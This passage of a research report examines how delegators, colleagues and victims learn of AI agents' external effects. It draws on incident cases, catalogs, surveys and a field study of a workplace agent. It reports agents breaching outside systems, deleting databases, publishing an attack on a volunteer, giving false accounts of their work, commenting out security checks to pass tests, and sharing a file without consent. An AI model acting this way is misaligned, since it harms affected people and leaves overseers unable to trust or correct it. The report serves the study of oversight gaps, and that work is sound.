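Shambaugh writes on his blog that the agent also linked to the post in the project's discussion of the proposed change, so the maintainers learned of it where they already followed the work. The exact delay is uncertain but was probably short. Unlike the agents in the earlier cases, this one disclosed its outside action in the shared workspace, though evidently to press its complaint.

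The person running the agent found out later and knew less. The operator came forward anonymously some days afterward and denied telling the agent to attack anyone or reading the post before it went up. By this account, the operator learned of the trouble after publication, from the agent's messages about the negative feedback, and replied with little more than advice to act more professionally. Nobody outside can verify this, and an anonymous operator has an obvious motive to say that the agent acted alone.

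The operator could have looked at the blog at any time. The case also shows that an agent's reports can arrive and still leave out what matters. A busy person can answer a message like "People dislike my post" without discovering that the agent has published an attack on a named volunteer. It is unclear how much detail the agent's messages gave.

Shambaugh had a different problem. The agent's separate account made it clear that a machine had written the post, but not who was responsible for it. Until the operator came forward, Shambaugh did not know whom to ask to take the post down.

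### Two intrusions by a developer's own agents

The agents in the last two cases belonged to OpenAI, which develops the models they ran on. They were not office teammates, and no team was following their work in a shared document or repository. The cases therefore don't show how colleagues find out what an agent did, but they include the dates when the operator and the victim each found out.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, suffered a breach from 11 to 13 July 2026. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, so its staff had noticed within five days of the start. On 20 July, nine days after the breach began and four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely cause, according to its August technical report. OpenAI and two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports on 26 August.

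Hugging Face, the victim, learned of the breach before OpenAI, the operator of the agents. Hugging Face could see that something had happened on its systems but not whose agents were responsible. OpenAI was able to trace the agents but apparently did not connect them with a breach until after the disclosure. The order of events suggests that the disclosure prompted OpenAI to look, but doesn't prove it. Similarly, an office team might search its agents' logs only after a vendor complains of strange requests.

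In the other case, the operator knew first. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the government agency that administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI became aware of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access. It is unclear what alerted OpenAI or whether anyone at Services Australia had noticed something odd in the meantime.

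The 84 days consist of two delays. OpenAI found out in August, after 44 to 74 days depending on the date, and the government found out 10 to 40 days later. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, but the second depended on when people who already knew decided to pass the information on. The same kind of delay occurs in a team when a delegator learns on Tuesday what an agent did on Monday but doesn't tell colleagues until a meeting the following week.

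### The six cases by channel and delay

In four of the six cases, how the first person found out is unknown. Reports tend to describe the agent's action precisely, often timing it to the second, but are vague about how anyone learned of it. Where the delay is known, it depends more on how disruptive the effect was than on how well any system recorded it.

| Case | First known to notice | Channel | Delay | Others who found out |
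|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, production database | The founder, as delegator | Unknown | Under 10 minutes | Railway, from the founder's complaint, within 10 minutes; rental firms, by the next day |
| Replit, production database | The user, as delegator | Unknown; either missing data or the agent's report | Unknown | Unknown |
| Azure, oversized database | The developer, as delegator | Bill | Six months | Unknown |
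| Matplotlib, hostile post | The project's maintainers, as outsiders | The agent's link in the project discussion | Unknown, probably short | The operator, from the agent's messages after publication |
| Hugging Face, breach | Hugging Face, as victim | Unknown | At most 5 days from the start | OpenAI, 9 days from the start |
| Medicare portal, access | OpenAI, as operator | Unknown | 44 to 74 days | The Australian government, 84 days |

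## How often discovery comes late: incident counts and surveys

Researchers have compiled collections of a few dozen to several hundred incidents, compared with the six cases above, and pollsters have asked firms about their own incidents. Nearly all of these collections record what the agent did and how much harm followed. Few record when anyone noticed, and none records when the delegator's colleagues found out.

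### The 290 reports of agents misusing files

The most useful collection for this question comes from Zhong and colleagues, who studied 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files on their users' computers. Users had filed 205 of them as issues on GitHub, where many software makers take bug reports. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, but more than half involve Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Zhong and colleagues excluded duplicates and any report in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

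They then sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated attacks), and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They analyzed impact only for the 207 incidents and exploits.

They first read 100 reports by hand and defined the labels. An AI agent then labeled all 290, which let them compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. Their description of this procedure doesn't include a rate of agreement. A label such as "the user noticed later" also depends on what the report's writer happened to mention.

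| Question | Answer, among reports where it is known |
|---|---|
| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| What did the agent do afterward? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognized the harm and apologized 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| Where was the harm? | Outside the project 42%: system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets such as passwords 13% |
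| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, not fully 40% |

The first two rows show that agents mostly carried on as if nothing had happened, and that users mostly noticed at once anyway. Each percentage leaves out reports that lack the relevant detail, so the two rows have different bases. If the bases were the same, at least 51% of the reports would involve both an agent that carried on and a user who noticed at once. Those users must have found out from a missing file or a broken program, because the agent wasn't telling them. For local files, then, a symptom can alert the delegator even when the agent's report is useless, at least if the delegator is sitting in front of whatever broke.

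Zhong et al. mention deleted code among the cases that users noticed later. When an error message disappears along with the code, the user may mistake the deletion for a repair. Colleagues in the staging example make a similar mistake when they see a one-line commit followed by a working deployment.

The 83% figure counts problems noticed "at once", which means soon after the agent acted. If an agent overwrites a file that has no backup, noticing in a minute can be as bad as noticing in a month, and 40% of the reports with known recoverability describe a loss that the user could not fully repair. Somebody also assigned the "at once" label from the text of a complaint, and nobody timed the discovery.

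The figure also covers only the affected user, usually the person who had delegated the work. The labels don't record whether that user had colleagues or what those colleagues knew.

The 42% covers harm outside the project's folder, mostly on the same computer, so it also doesn't measure the external effects that matter to a team. If an agent wipes a developer's home folder, the developer will soon go looking for it, but an email to a customer leaves nothing missing to prompt a search.

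Secrets are the exception. The 8% of users who never noticed were typically victims of silent credential theft, which leaves every file in place. Most external effects are similarly hard to notice, since a sent email, a registered webhook or a larger database leaves the delegator's screen looking normal. The 8% group is therefore probably a better starting point than the 83% for guessing how often people notice external effects, though the study has no count of them.

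### What the other collections record

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a project to rebuild reported incidents offline and see whether current models repeat them. To catalog the incidents, the team had AI agents search the web in six rounds, which turned up 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. After checking the sources, the team kept the 199 in which an action chosen by the agent involved caused the harm.

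Among the catalog's 199 incidents, those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. The nearly sixfold rise in incidents without an attacker could come from more agents at work or from more people writing about them, and the catalog can't separate the two. Only 72 of the 199 caused harm in the wild. The others are mostly attacks that researchers demonstrated, plus vendors' own evaluations and reports on attack campaigns. In 62 of the 72, there was no attacker, and an agent carried out its task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that the live site also used.

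ROGUE-AI labels each incident by its setting, root cause, adversary and harm, and by whether re-creating it would need model training and whether the agent's decision caused it. None of the six labels covers who noticed the incident or when. Adding such a label from press coverage would be hard. When Wang, Alam and colleagues compared the records with more detailed sources, they had to correct 76 of 253, usually a number, a date or a model's name. A discovery delay is the difference between two dates, so an error in either would make it wrong. One headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster had attributed the deletion to human error after an investigation.

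The largest registry devoted to agents has 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was compiled from 602 candidates in 17 kinds of source, with duplicates merged. Each record covers the agent's autonomy and capabilities, how the trouble began, the consequences, the guardrails and any remedy. The field closest to a discovery channel records how the event became public. It separates 110 attacks or attempts in the wild, 92 failures without an adversary, 199 vulnerabilities that surfaced through responsible disclosure, and 86 research demonstrations. A company might have learned of one of those 92 failures from an alert, an angry customer or an invoice, but the record would not show which. The paper describes no field for when anyone first noticed the event.

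Kumar and colleagues say the registry can't support failure rates because it has no count of all the agents or runs from which the incidents came. They also checked how much the choice of sources matters. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involve realized harm, but excluding records from the ten largest source websites raises the figure to 40%.

The GitHub study by Al Hasan and Biswas began with 16,586 issues. Three language models voted on which ones described safety failures, which left 789, and human readers confirmed 547 of those. The annotators coded severity, downstream impact, what the user wanted, what the agent did, signs of its autonomy and contributing factors, but not when the reporter noticed the failure. The six-month delay in the case of the oversized Azure database is known only because the reporter mentioned it.

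They rate 326 of the 547 failures high or critical. Their severity scale does include "silent degradation", such as an agent commenting out security logic to get past failing tests, which they place one grade lower. The collection probably overlaps with Zhong and colleagues' 205 GitHub issues, since both draw on reports about the same products, so adding the two would count some events twice. Someone could read the 547 issues and record how each failure was discovered, as Zhong and colleagues did for files. This would take little work and would at least extend the count beyond the file system.

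*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often people discover problems late. It sorts a broader collection of 695 incidents from two public catalogs, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. In 152 incidents (22%), nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people. A person was involved at each step in 114 of these, for example in using a chatbot's answers. The other 38 were among the 242 incidents involving more autonomous systems, about 16% of that group. A separate category, also with 38 incidents, covers users who could not tell what an agent was doing or had already done. In one of these, an Amazon Alexa speaker sent a couple's private conversation to the husband's employee, and the couple found out when the employee told them.

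The 22% covers errors that did damage before anyone caught them, whether that took a minute or a year, and doesn't show who caught them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues list information that the two catalogs should record but don't, including the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions since a person was last involved, and who bore the harm. Their list does not include the time of discovery.

### Two studies that did code discovery

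In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026), an independent researcher, sorts failures of AI systems in general by how they are discovered. Immediate failures set off an alert within minutes, while people discover delayed ones within hours or days. Silent failures surface only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent.

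Users noticed at once in 83% of Zhong and colleagues' reports, while 53% of Bajaj's incidents stayed hidden for weeks or months. Part of the gap comes from subject matter. Bajaj includes invented legal citations and the British Post Office's faulty accounting software, which has little to do with agents. But the sources probably matter as much. Bajaj drew on court documents, regulatory filings and published postmortems, and problems that reach court have usually gone on for some time. Zhong and colleagues drew mostly on complaints from users who had just lost something and noticed.

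*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) is a log of silent failures, those that raised no error, in one working system over time. The system was a program that runs language-model agents and sends their output to its users. According to the study, people found about 70% of these failures by reading the output and noticing that something looked off. Some discoveries began with a remark, such as that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Finding a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it, and failures lasted longest where no test or person was checking.

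The data comes from one system, the 70% is a rough share, and the failures were mostly faults in the machinery around the agents. By definition, the data excludes failures that automated tests caught. Unlike any of the big catalogs, though, it shows how each kind of failure was discovered. People found failures mainly by reading output that the system delivered to them, and a webhook or a permission change delivers no output to read.

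| Collection | Records | When somebody noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 207 | At once, later or never | The affected user only |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues (ROGUE-AI) | 199 | Not coded | Not coded |
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | Not coded | Only how the event became public |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 | Not coded | Not coded |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 695 | Only whether the harm came first | Not coded |
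| Bajaj | 36 | Immediate, delayed or silent | Not coded separately |
| *When Errors Become Narratives* | One system | Roughly | By channel, as rough shares |

### How reporting distorts the counts

Suppose that agents cause 1,000 external effects, and people notice half of them promptly and the other half late or never. Suppose also that one in ten of the promptly noticed effects is reported publicly, because the person is annoyed and the session is still open, but only one in a hundred of the rest is. The public record then contains 50 prompt cases and 5 late ones. Late cases make up 9% of the reports, although half of all the effects were noticed late or never. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to every collection above.

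In general, let *p* be the true share of effects that people find late or never, *a* the chance that a promptly noticed effect gets reported, and *b* the chance for the rest. The share of late cases among reports is

*q* = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

Rearranged in terms of odds, this becomes

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*a* / *b*) × *q* / (1 − *q*).

The true odds are therefore the reported odds multiplied by *a*/*b*, the factor by which prompt discovery makes a report more likely. Zhong and colleagues' figure of 83% noticed at once makes *q* 17%, and the table shows what that would imply for different values of *a*/*b*.

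| Promptly noticed effects are … as likely to be reported | True share found late or never |
|---|---|
| half | 9% |
| equally | 17% |
| twice | 29% |
| five times | 51% |
| ten times | 67% |

Nobody has measured the factor. It is natural to assume it is well above one, since a person who finds odd data months later may not connect it with an agent and may no longer have the session to quote from. But for some effects it could be below one, because delay makes harm larger and larger harm is more worth reporting. If the developer with the oversized Azure database had found it on the first day, there would have been almost nothing to complain about. Catalogs miss many small mistakes that somebody caught in time, as well as large ones that nobody caught.

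For effects that nobody notices, *b* is close to zero. The few on record come from security researchers, who choose what to demonstrate. If *b* is exactly zero, *q* is zero whatever the true share is, so reweighting cannot recover the true share.

More catalogs would help only with incidents that are already public. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one catalog, 16 in the other and 6 in both. Ecologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the two catalogs had picked their incidents independently, the total would be about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53, and the catalogs together hold 30 of those. The total is probably higher, because both catalogs follow the news and so probably did not pick independently. Either way, the method estimates only how many incidents could have reached a catalog, which leaves out cases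 such as an email that no colleague ever heard of.

### What firms tell pollsters

Surveys avoid part of this problem, because a firm can privately admit to an incident that it would never publish. But respondents cannot report incidents their firm missed, and most recent surveys come from companies that sell a remedy.

*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, September 2026) reports a poll in which 53% of UK respondents said this, against 31% across all the countries surveyed. The Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers (CIOs), the executives in charge of a company's computing, in eight countries in July. Wprost's *AI-Agent sprawl* notes that the poll's client, Dataiku, sells tools for managing AI.

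"Gone rogue" is the headline's phrase. Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge* gives wording closer to the survey question, which was about an agent that went against a company's intentions, policies or expectations without exceeding its technical limits. The staging example fits that description fairly well, since the agent had every permission it used and a manager might still have objected to the email. The 31% (53% in Britain) are CIOs who said such an incident had affected customers, finances, compliance or operations. Another 48% overall said their firm had caught the incident before it had any such impact, so 79% had experienced one in some form.

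Of those who had encountered one, about three in five claim to have caught it in time. This is the closest any of the surveys comes to measuring timing, but it doesn't show whether anybody knew beforehand, because a firm can catch an agent after it has changed something but before the change has an "impact". The remaining 21% must also include some firms where it happened and nobody noticed. And the CIOs had reason to put things in a good light, since 87% of them, according to Wprost, had heard from their chief executive that their job depended on results from AI.

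The differences between countries are hard to interpret. In the United Arab Emirates, only 18% reported an impact and 62% said they had caught the problem first, which Dataiku's chief executive takes as a sign that firms there are unusually good at catching bad behavior. But those firms also run the most agents of any country surveyed, and only 18% of their CIOs claim a fully unified view of them, so they could also be reporting few impacts because they see few.

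The British sample may also be small. Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* lists 600 interviews for an earlier poll by the same two companies, 75 of them in Britain. All were at companies with yearly revenue of at least $500 million or the regional equivalent. If the July poll had a similar British sample, the margin of error on the 53% would be about 11 percentage points either way.

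Of the British firms, 49% could reconstruct what an agent that broke the rules had done, and 68% would need more than a day to detect and stop one. Gulf News reports that 10% of firms across all countries surveyed could reliably identify and contain a problematic agent within one to two hours. The last two figures combine the time to find an agent with the time to stop it, so a firm that notices in a minute but needs two days to shut the agent down everywhere gives the same answer as one that needs two days to notice.

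Salt Labs, the research arm of the security company Salt Security, asked more than 380 security and technology professionals whether an agent had done something in the past 12 months that "wasn't intended, expected, or authorized". ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 49.8% had confirmed or suspected this. More than half of those, or at least about a quarter of all respondents, described an unauthorized call to an outside service or an unauthorized transaction. This is the only figure in these surveys specifically about effects outside the firm's own systems.

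Suspicions can make up much of a "confirmed or suspected" figure. In the same survey, 33% said they had found an unauthorized or badly configured server for connecting agents to tools, while 54% had confirmed or suspected one. If suspicions add as much to the figure for unintended actions, the confirmed share would be closer to 30%.

Respondents to this survey reported more difficulty tracing agents than Dataiku's did. Only 12.5% could consistently follow an agent's path from the first instruction through its tools to the outcome, and more than 60% would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what a particular agent did the day before. ITPro also cites a survey for Aembit, which sells access controls for software, in which 68% of organizations could not accurately tell an agent's activity from a person's.

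A fourth survey, by the research firm EMA, produced the highest headline figure. It found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, as Mascellino (2026) reported on 1 September in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. The figure is hard to interpret on its own, because acting beyond scope could mean reading one folder too many or writing to a customer.

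| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris Poll for Dataiku | 685 CIOs in eight countries | An agent broke intent, policy or expectations, with actual impact | 31% (Britain 53%) |
| Harris Poll for Dataiku | The same CIOs | The same, but the firm caught it before any impact | 48% |
| Salt Labs | Over 380 security and technology professionals | Confirmed or suspected unintended action in the past 12 months | 49.8% |
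| EMA | Enterprises | Agents acted beyond their intended scope | 65% |

Between 31% and 79% of firms reported trouble of this kind, depending on the wording of the question, and no question covered how long discovery took. All of this is weak evidence. The answers about tracing deserve somewhat more weight than the incident counts, because respondents can know what logs their firm keeps but can't know how many actions it has missed. But the respondents are executives and security staff, and what they know about an agent's email to a customer may be a poor guide to what the delegator's colleagues know.

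### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could avoid the selection problem by sampling external effects from the logs of the systems that agents changed, whether or not anyone had noticed them, and then asking the team what it knew. No study in the collections above has this design, although it isn't unusual.

The first step is to list every external effect that agents caused in, say, 20 teams over three months. The researcher would compile the list from the audit logs of the mail, ticketing and cloud systems, and check it against the harness's record of tool calls. If most firms can't tell an agent's activity from a person's, they can't supply this list. The teams that could take part would have better logs than average and would probably notice more of what their agents do, so the study would tend to understate how often other teams discover these effects late.

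The researcher draws a random sample from the list within each kind of effect, such as emails, tickets, cloud changes and permission changes. Each kind needs its own quota because permission changes are rare and would hardly appear in a simple random sample. The researcher then weights the results to correct for the unequal sampling.

For each sampled effect, the researcher asks the delegator and two randomly chosen colleagues whether they knew of it, since when, and how they learned. Asking about an effect reveals it, so each person can be asked about it only once. To see how knowledge spreads, the researcher can randomly assign each effect to interviews after a day, a week or a month. Including a few invented effects would show how many people say yes to be agreeable. Where possible, the researcher should check claimed dates against messages or opened notifications, since people are poor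 at remembering when they learned something.

The denominator is the number of person–effect pairs, counted separately for delegators and colleagues. The four external effects in the staging example would give 4 pairs for the developer and 8 for two colleagues. Pairs in which the person still doesn't know of the effect after a month stay in the denominator, because dropping them would repeat the error of averaging only the delays that people remember. This would give the share of colleagues who know of an effect after a day, a week and a month.

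That share will look misleadingly bad if it covers every action, because nobody needs to know about every calendar invitation. Somebody outside the team who doesn't know the answers should rate in advance whether a colleague in that role would have needed to know about each action. Without this step, the study would mostly measure how many trivial things agents do.

With 400 effects and one answer for each, an estimate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way if the effects were independent, but they are not, because some teams talk more than others. With 20 effects from each of 20 teams and a modest correlation of 0.1 within teams, the margin grows to about 8 points. That is still small enough to tell whether colleagues miss a tenth of what they need to know or half of it. The practical problems are harder. Somebody has to read the teams' sent mail, and people who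 know that a researcher is asking about their agents will start to watch them more closely.

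## A field study of an agent placed in working teams

Nobody appears to have run a field study of an agent placed in working teams. The closest published work is Google's interview study of one (Qadri et al.), the source of the earlier example of overnight comments. Most of its evidence concerns colleagues, the group missing from the incident collections.

### Team Agent and the people around it

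Qadri and colleagues call the agent Team Agent and describe its setting only as a large technology company. The agent had its own account and could file bugs, schedule meetings, comment on documents and message people. It was proactive, meaning it acted on what it found in chats and files without waiting for a request. More than 20 teams used it over five months, in more than 41,000 turns of conversation.

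In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams for an average of 45 minutes. Eleven of the people were software engineers, and the rest were program managers, research scientists and a product manager. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less. The researchers asked each person to recall one time when the agent had helped the team and one when it had harmed the team.

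The division between delegator and colleagues no longer holds when an agent acts on its own initiative. If it comments on a document at night because two files conflict, nobody assigned it that task and nobody expects a report the next morning, so everyone on the team is in the position of a colleague.

Participants could describe only what they had come across, so the interviews can't show how often any of this happened or uncover effects that nobody noticed. The researchers left analysis of the agent's logs to future work. The 41,000 turns show that the teams talked with the agent a good deal, but not what it changed. The study also covers only one company, whose employees like to try new technology, and one very forward agent.

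Some of the agent's developers co-wrote the paper, which might have biased the findings in the agent's favor. The interviewers told participants that they had not helped build the agent and that its developers would not see the raw data. The findings are unflattering enough that this bias was probably small.

### Interruptions in place of an account

The agent treated every file in a team's folder as equally current. On one team, it mistook differences between drafts of documents for contradictions and left comments asking people to correct them. Developers found the notifications the next day and interrupted their regular work to deal with them. One participant said it "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning".

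The delay was short, but each notification covered only one comment, and nobody received a summary of the night's work. A message saying that the agent had flagged every difference between the old and new drafts would have exposed the mistake at once, and the team could have dismissed all the comments together. Instead, the developers had to work out what the agent had done from the individual comments.

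Another team's agent tagged the team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because it mistook the executive for someone who fixes bugs. The bug tracker accurately recorded all 16 tags, but it is unclear whether the team noticed them there or heard about them from the vice-president, who was not involved in the daily work on bugs and had the most reason to complain.

The agent could also fill the shared workspace without interrupting anyone. It turned informal brainstorming into documents, "so many documents that no one has ever opened or read", according to a participant. The team did not know what these documents contained, even though they were in its own workspace. A team can miss what an agent does inside the workspace if there is enough other material there.

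A participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When somebody in the chat asked how it was going, the participant replied that it looked good and that they were eager to show it to everyone. The agent, which had access to the file but not the participant's consent to share it, then posted the link. The participant saw this immediately, but so did their colleagues, so it was too late to prevent the disclosure. The colleagues could presumably have opened the file before, but nobody had pointed them to it.

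Mistakes like these make later notices less useful. One participant learned early on not to trust the agent and began to ignore it, which means ignoring its accurate messages too. Another felt obliged to "watch its every action at the moment". Neither is a good way for a team to stay informed, and if a team has both kinds of member, some will know far more about the agent's work than others.

The agent sometimes helped colleagues learn about each other's work. A participant had sent a design document to the team chat, where it went unnoticed for a month. When a technical lead asked the agent for good design documents, it found this one, and the team approved it.

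### When a reaction looks like help

When someone asks for help in a team chat, colleagues judge from the replies whether anybody is dealing with the problem. One participant said that when the agent reacted to such a thread, colleagues assumed someone was handling the issue and stayed silent, when "really it's the agent and they're not helping me at all." The participant called this a bystander effect, after the finding in psychology that people help less readily when they think others will.

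Another participant said the agent's emojis could be misleading. Team members add an emoji to a message to show that they have seen it or dealt with it, so when the agent added emojis in the middle of conversations, people had to work out whether they meant anything.

The trace in these cases correctly showed that the agent had reacted, but people drew the wrong inference from it. As in the air traffic control room, feedthrough informs people only if they know what a change means. A reaction in a chat used to be a fairly reliable sign that a colleague had noticed the message and might act, but an agent's reaction means only that a program has processed the message.

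This also differs from the false reports in Lia and Roy Dipta's tests. The agent may never have claimed to be solving anything, in which case checking its statements against the facts would find no error.

External effects can produce the same misunderstanding. In the staging example, a colleague who comes across the vendor ticket will assume that whoever opened it is following it up. If the agent's report left the ticket out, the developer doesn't know it exists, and the vendor's questions go unanswered. It would have been better if the colleague had never seen the ticket, because they would have opened a new one and followed it up themselves.

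The evidence for the false signal is thin. It comes from one person's account of why colleagues kept quiet, and they may have been busy. The company could test it by using the chat logs to compare how long people waited for a human answer when the agent reacted and when it did not. The comparison would have to account for the type of question, because the agent may react more often to hard questions.

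### Private messages and a hidden memory

The agent's private messages were the study's clearest example of effects outside the shared workspace. In one case, an engineering lead told the agent in a team-wide channel to "stop talking". The agent replied privately that it would rather receive such feedback offline than in public. The lead was impressed and posted a screenshot to the group.

The rest of the team therefore learned of the message from its recipient. This is unreliable, since people pass on funny or outrageous messages and rarely mention dull ones. Seventeen interviews can't show how many private messages recipients never mentioned to their teams.

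Some people didn't know that the agent could write to them. The feature was off unless a team set up a list of permitted recipients. One participant complained about the messages and did not remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. An administrator may have set up the list without telling everyone.

The agent's memory was even harder to inspect. One participant asked the agent to respond less often and it agreed, but the participant said, "I have no idea where that updated in her memory."

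Colleagues who had not seen the exchange would know less. The same participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. If one of the nine asks for silence, the other eight may notice only that the agent has stopped answering them, with no message or setting to explain why. The change is inside the agent and not in an outside system, but it affects everyone who works with it.

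One copy of the agent could share its memory across several chats. Participants worried that it might reveal something from a chat of 20 people in one of 1,500, though they did not report this happening. The developers had already stopped the agent from using one-to-one conversations in group chats. This protected confidences, but some participants found it made the agent less useful.

### Edits that people could not easily isolate

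According to Qadri and colleagues, chat and document programs assume that behind every action is a person who can explain it, take the blame for it, and recognize and undo a mistake. When Team Agent set off a cascade of edits in a shared document, the software gave people no easy way to isolate the agent's changes, audit them or roll them back.

The agent had its own account, so people could tell its edits from a colleague's. But the account did not group the changes that belonged to one mistake or provide a way to remove them while keeping other people's work. Restoring last night's version of a document also deletes whatever colleagues wrote in it this morning.

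Google is testing workplace agents for its business customers, and gives each agent its own email address, calendar and directory entry. Wprost's *Gemini pracuje jak kolega z zespołu. Google pokazuje agenta AI dla firm* reports that every action is recorded under the agent's name. This, too, identifies who did something but leaves open how to undo it.

Qadri and colleagues recommend separate permissions for agents, visible marks on what an agent does in a chat, and a clean way to reverse a whole sequence of its actions. They based these recommendations on participants' complaints and did not test them. Their example is also a relatively easy case, since changes to a shared document can be reversed by restoring an old version, which isn't possible with an email sent to a customer.

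Some teams dealt with the difficulty by limiting what the agent did and where. One treated it as a new hire and gave it only low-stakes tasks in the team's internal chats, where members could see and correct its mistakes. This gives up much of the purpose of a proactive agent, but it leaves the team few effects to discover outside the workspace.

### Unease at being watched

The teams wanted to see what the agent did, but they did not want it to see them. "It feels like big brother," one participant said. A coaching function made the discomfort worse by having the agent message people privately about the tone of what they had written. A participant who had seen this felt they had to be "super positive all the time" so that the agent would not complain.

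Some people responded by moving conversations out of the shared workspace. One moved discussions of hiring to a chat without the agent, and another made a private space to regain some autonomy. A third thought that their team might be using its chat less since the agent arrived. Nobody measured chat traffic, so this is only a guess, but if it is right, the agent reduced what colleagues knew about each other.

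Qadri and colleagues note that Team Agent collected and stored information much as the company's email and chat systems already did. People felt watched because it took part in conversations and behaved like a peer. A silent log might cause less unease, though perhaps only because people would forget about it.

The participants objected to the agent observing them, but nobody asked how they would feel about colleagues reading a record of the agent's work. Such a record would expose them too. If an entry shows that the agent emailed a customer at 3:10 at a developer's request, it also shows what the developer was working on then and what they chose not to do themselves. If the prompt is attached, colleagues can also see how the developer phrased the request and perhaps what they didn't understand.

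Leaving the prompt out would protect the developer, but colleagues would often lose the best evidence of the goal. A short statement of purpose, which the developer can correct before others see it, might meet both needs, though it would bring back some of the deliberate reporting that agents were supposed to remove.

### Who looks at an agent's pull requests

Researchers can count the people who attend to an agent's work on a software project, at least inside the repository. An agent usually submits its code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can comment on before someone merges it into the project. The site that hosts the repository keeps a public record of who took part.

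Raida (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, analyzed 25,264 pull requests by three coding agents in 2,361 repositories, all from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, one and the same person both reviewed the agent's change and added commits to it. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed it and changed nothing. Only 11.3% involved two or more people. (The count printed beside the first figure, 19,488, is 77% of the total, so one of the two numbers is slightly off.)

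"Reviewed" may overstate what people did with these pull requests. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the 33,596 agent-written pull requests from which Raida's sample comes. They found that 61% had no recorded review, and that other AI agents had done all the reviewing in most of the rest. People reviewed only 5,350, which would make up about 21% of Raida's sample even if all of them were in it. Raida also counts people who merged or closed a request as participants, so in most cases the "reviewer" was probably the person who did that.

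The commits may also overstate human involvement. Raida recognized an agent's commits by words such as "claude" or "codex" in the author's name or the message, so a commit that an agent made under the developer's name without such a word would count as the developer's own.

Neither problem adds a second person, so the finding that one human usually handles an agent's change still holds, and that human may have looked less closely than the label suggests. But GitHub records only people who act, so a colleague may read every notification, leave no comment, and not appear in the data. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) therefore goes further than the data when it states that the rest of the project never sees the code.

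Many people on these projects may have had few or no colleagues. Raida's 343 small projects, with one to five contributors each, averaged 50.2 agent pull requests, compared with 5.6 for medium projects and 6.7 for large ones. The small projects therefore probably accounted for more than half the total, and a person working alone can't share the reviewing. But one person handling the pull requests was still the most common pattern in large projects, and Raida told Help Net Security that it also persisted in the busiest small ones.

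Raida's data is also old for this subject. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025, around the time of Raida's sample, to about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for changes written by people.

That improvement is weaker evidence about teammates than it seems. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 21.5% of those written by people. They warn that the comparison can reverse depending on whether that developer is counted as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. For team awareness, the developer is better counted as an author, because a review by the person who delegated the work leaves teammates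 knowing no more than before.

Colleagues sometimes had no time to look at an agent's work before it was merged. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. Only 7 of 316 repositories had a stated policy on contributions from agents.

These habits limit the usefulness of listing an agent's external effects beside the commit. The whole team could find the list there, but often only the person who started the agent would open the pull request. In the staging example, the list would help the developer, who would learn on Thursday afternoon about the email, the ticket, the webhook and the larger database. Someone would still need to send it to the colleague who handles the invoice.

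## Experiments on previewing, undoing and reporting effects

Qadri and colleagues recommended a clean way to reverse an agent's actions but did not test one. Other researchers have tested parts of this idea in experiments, where they can plant a mistake and check exactly what changed. Most of these experiments measure the state of files, databases or mailboxes, and a few measure what the delegator decides.

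### When the request leaves the boundary open

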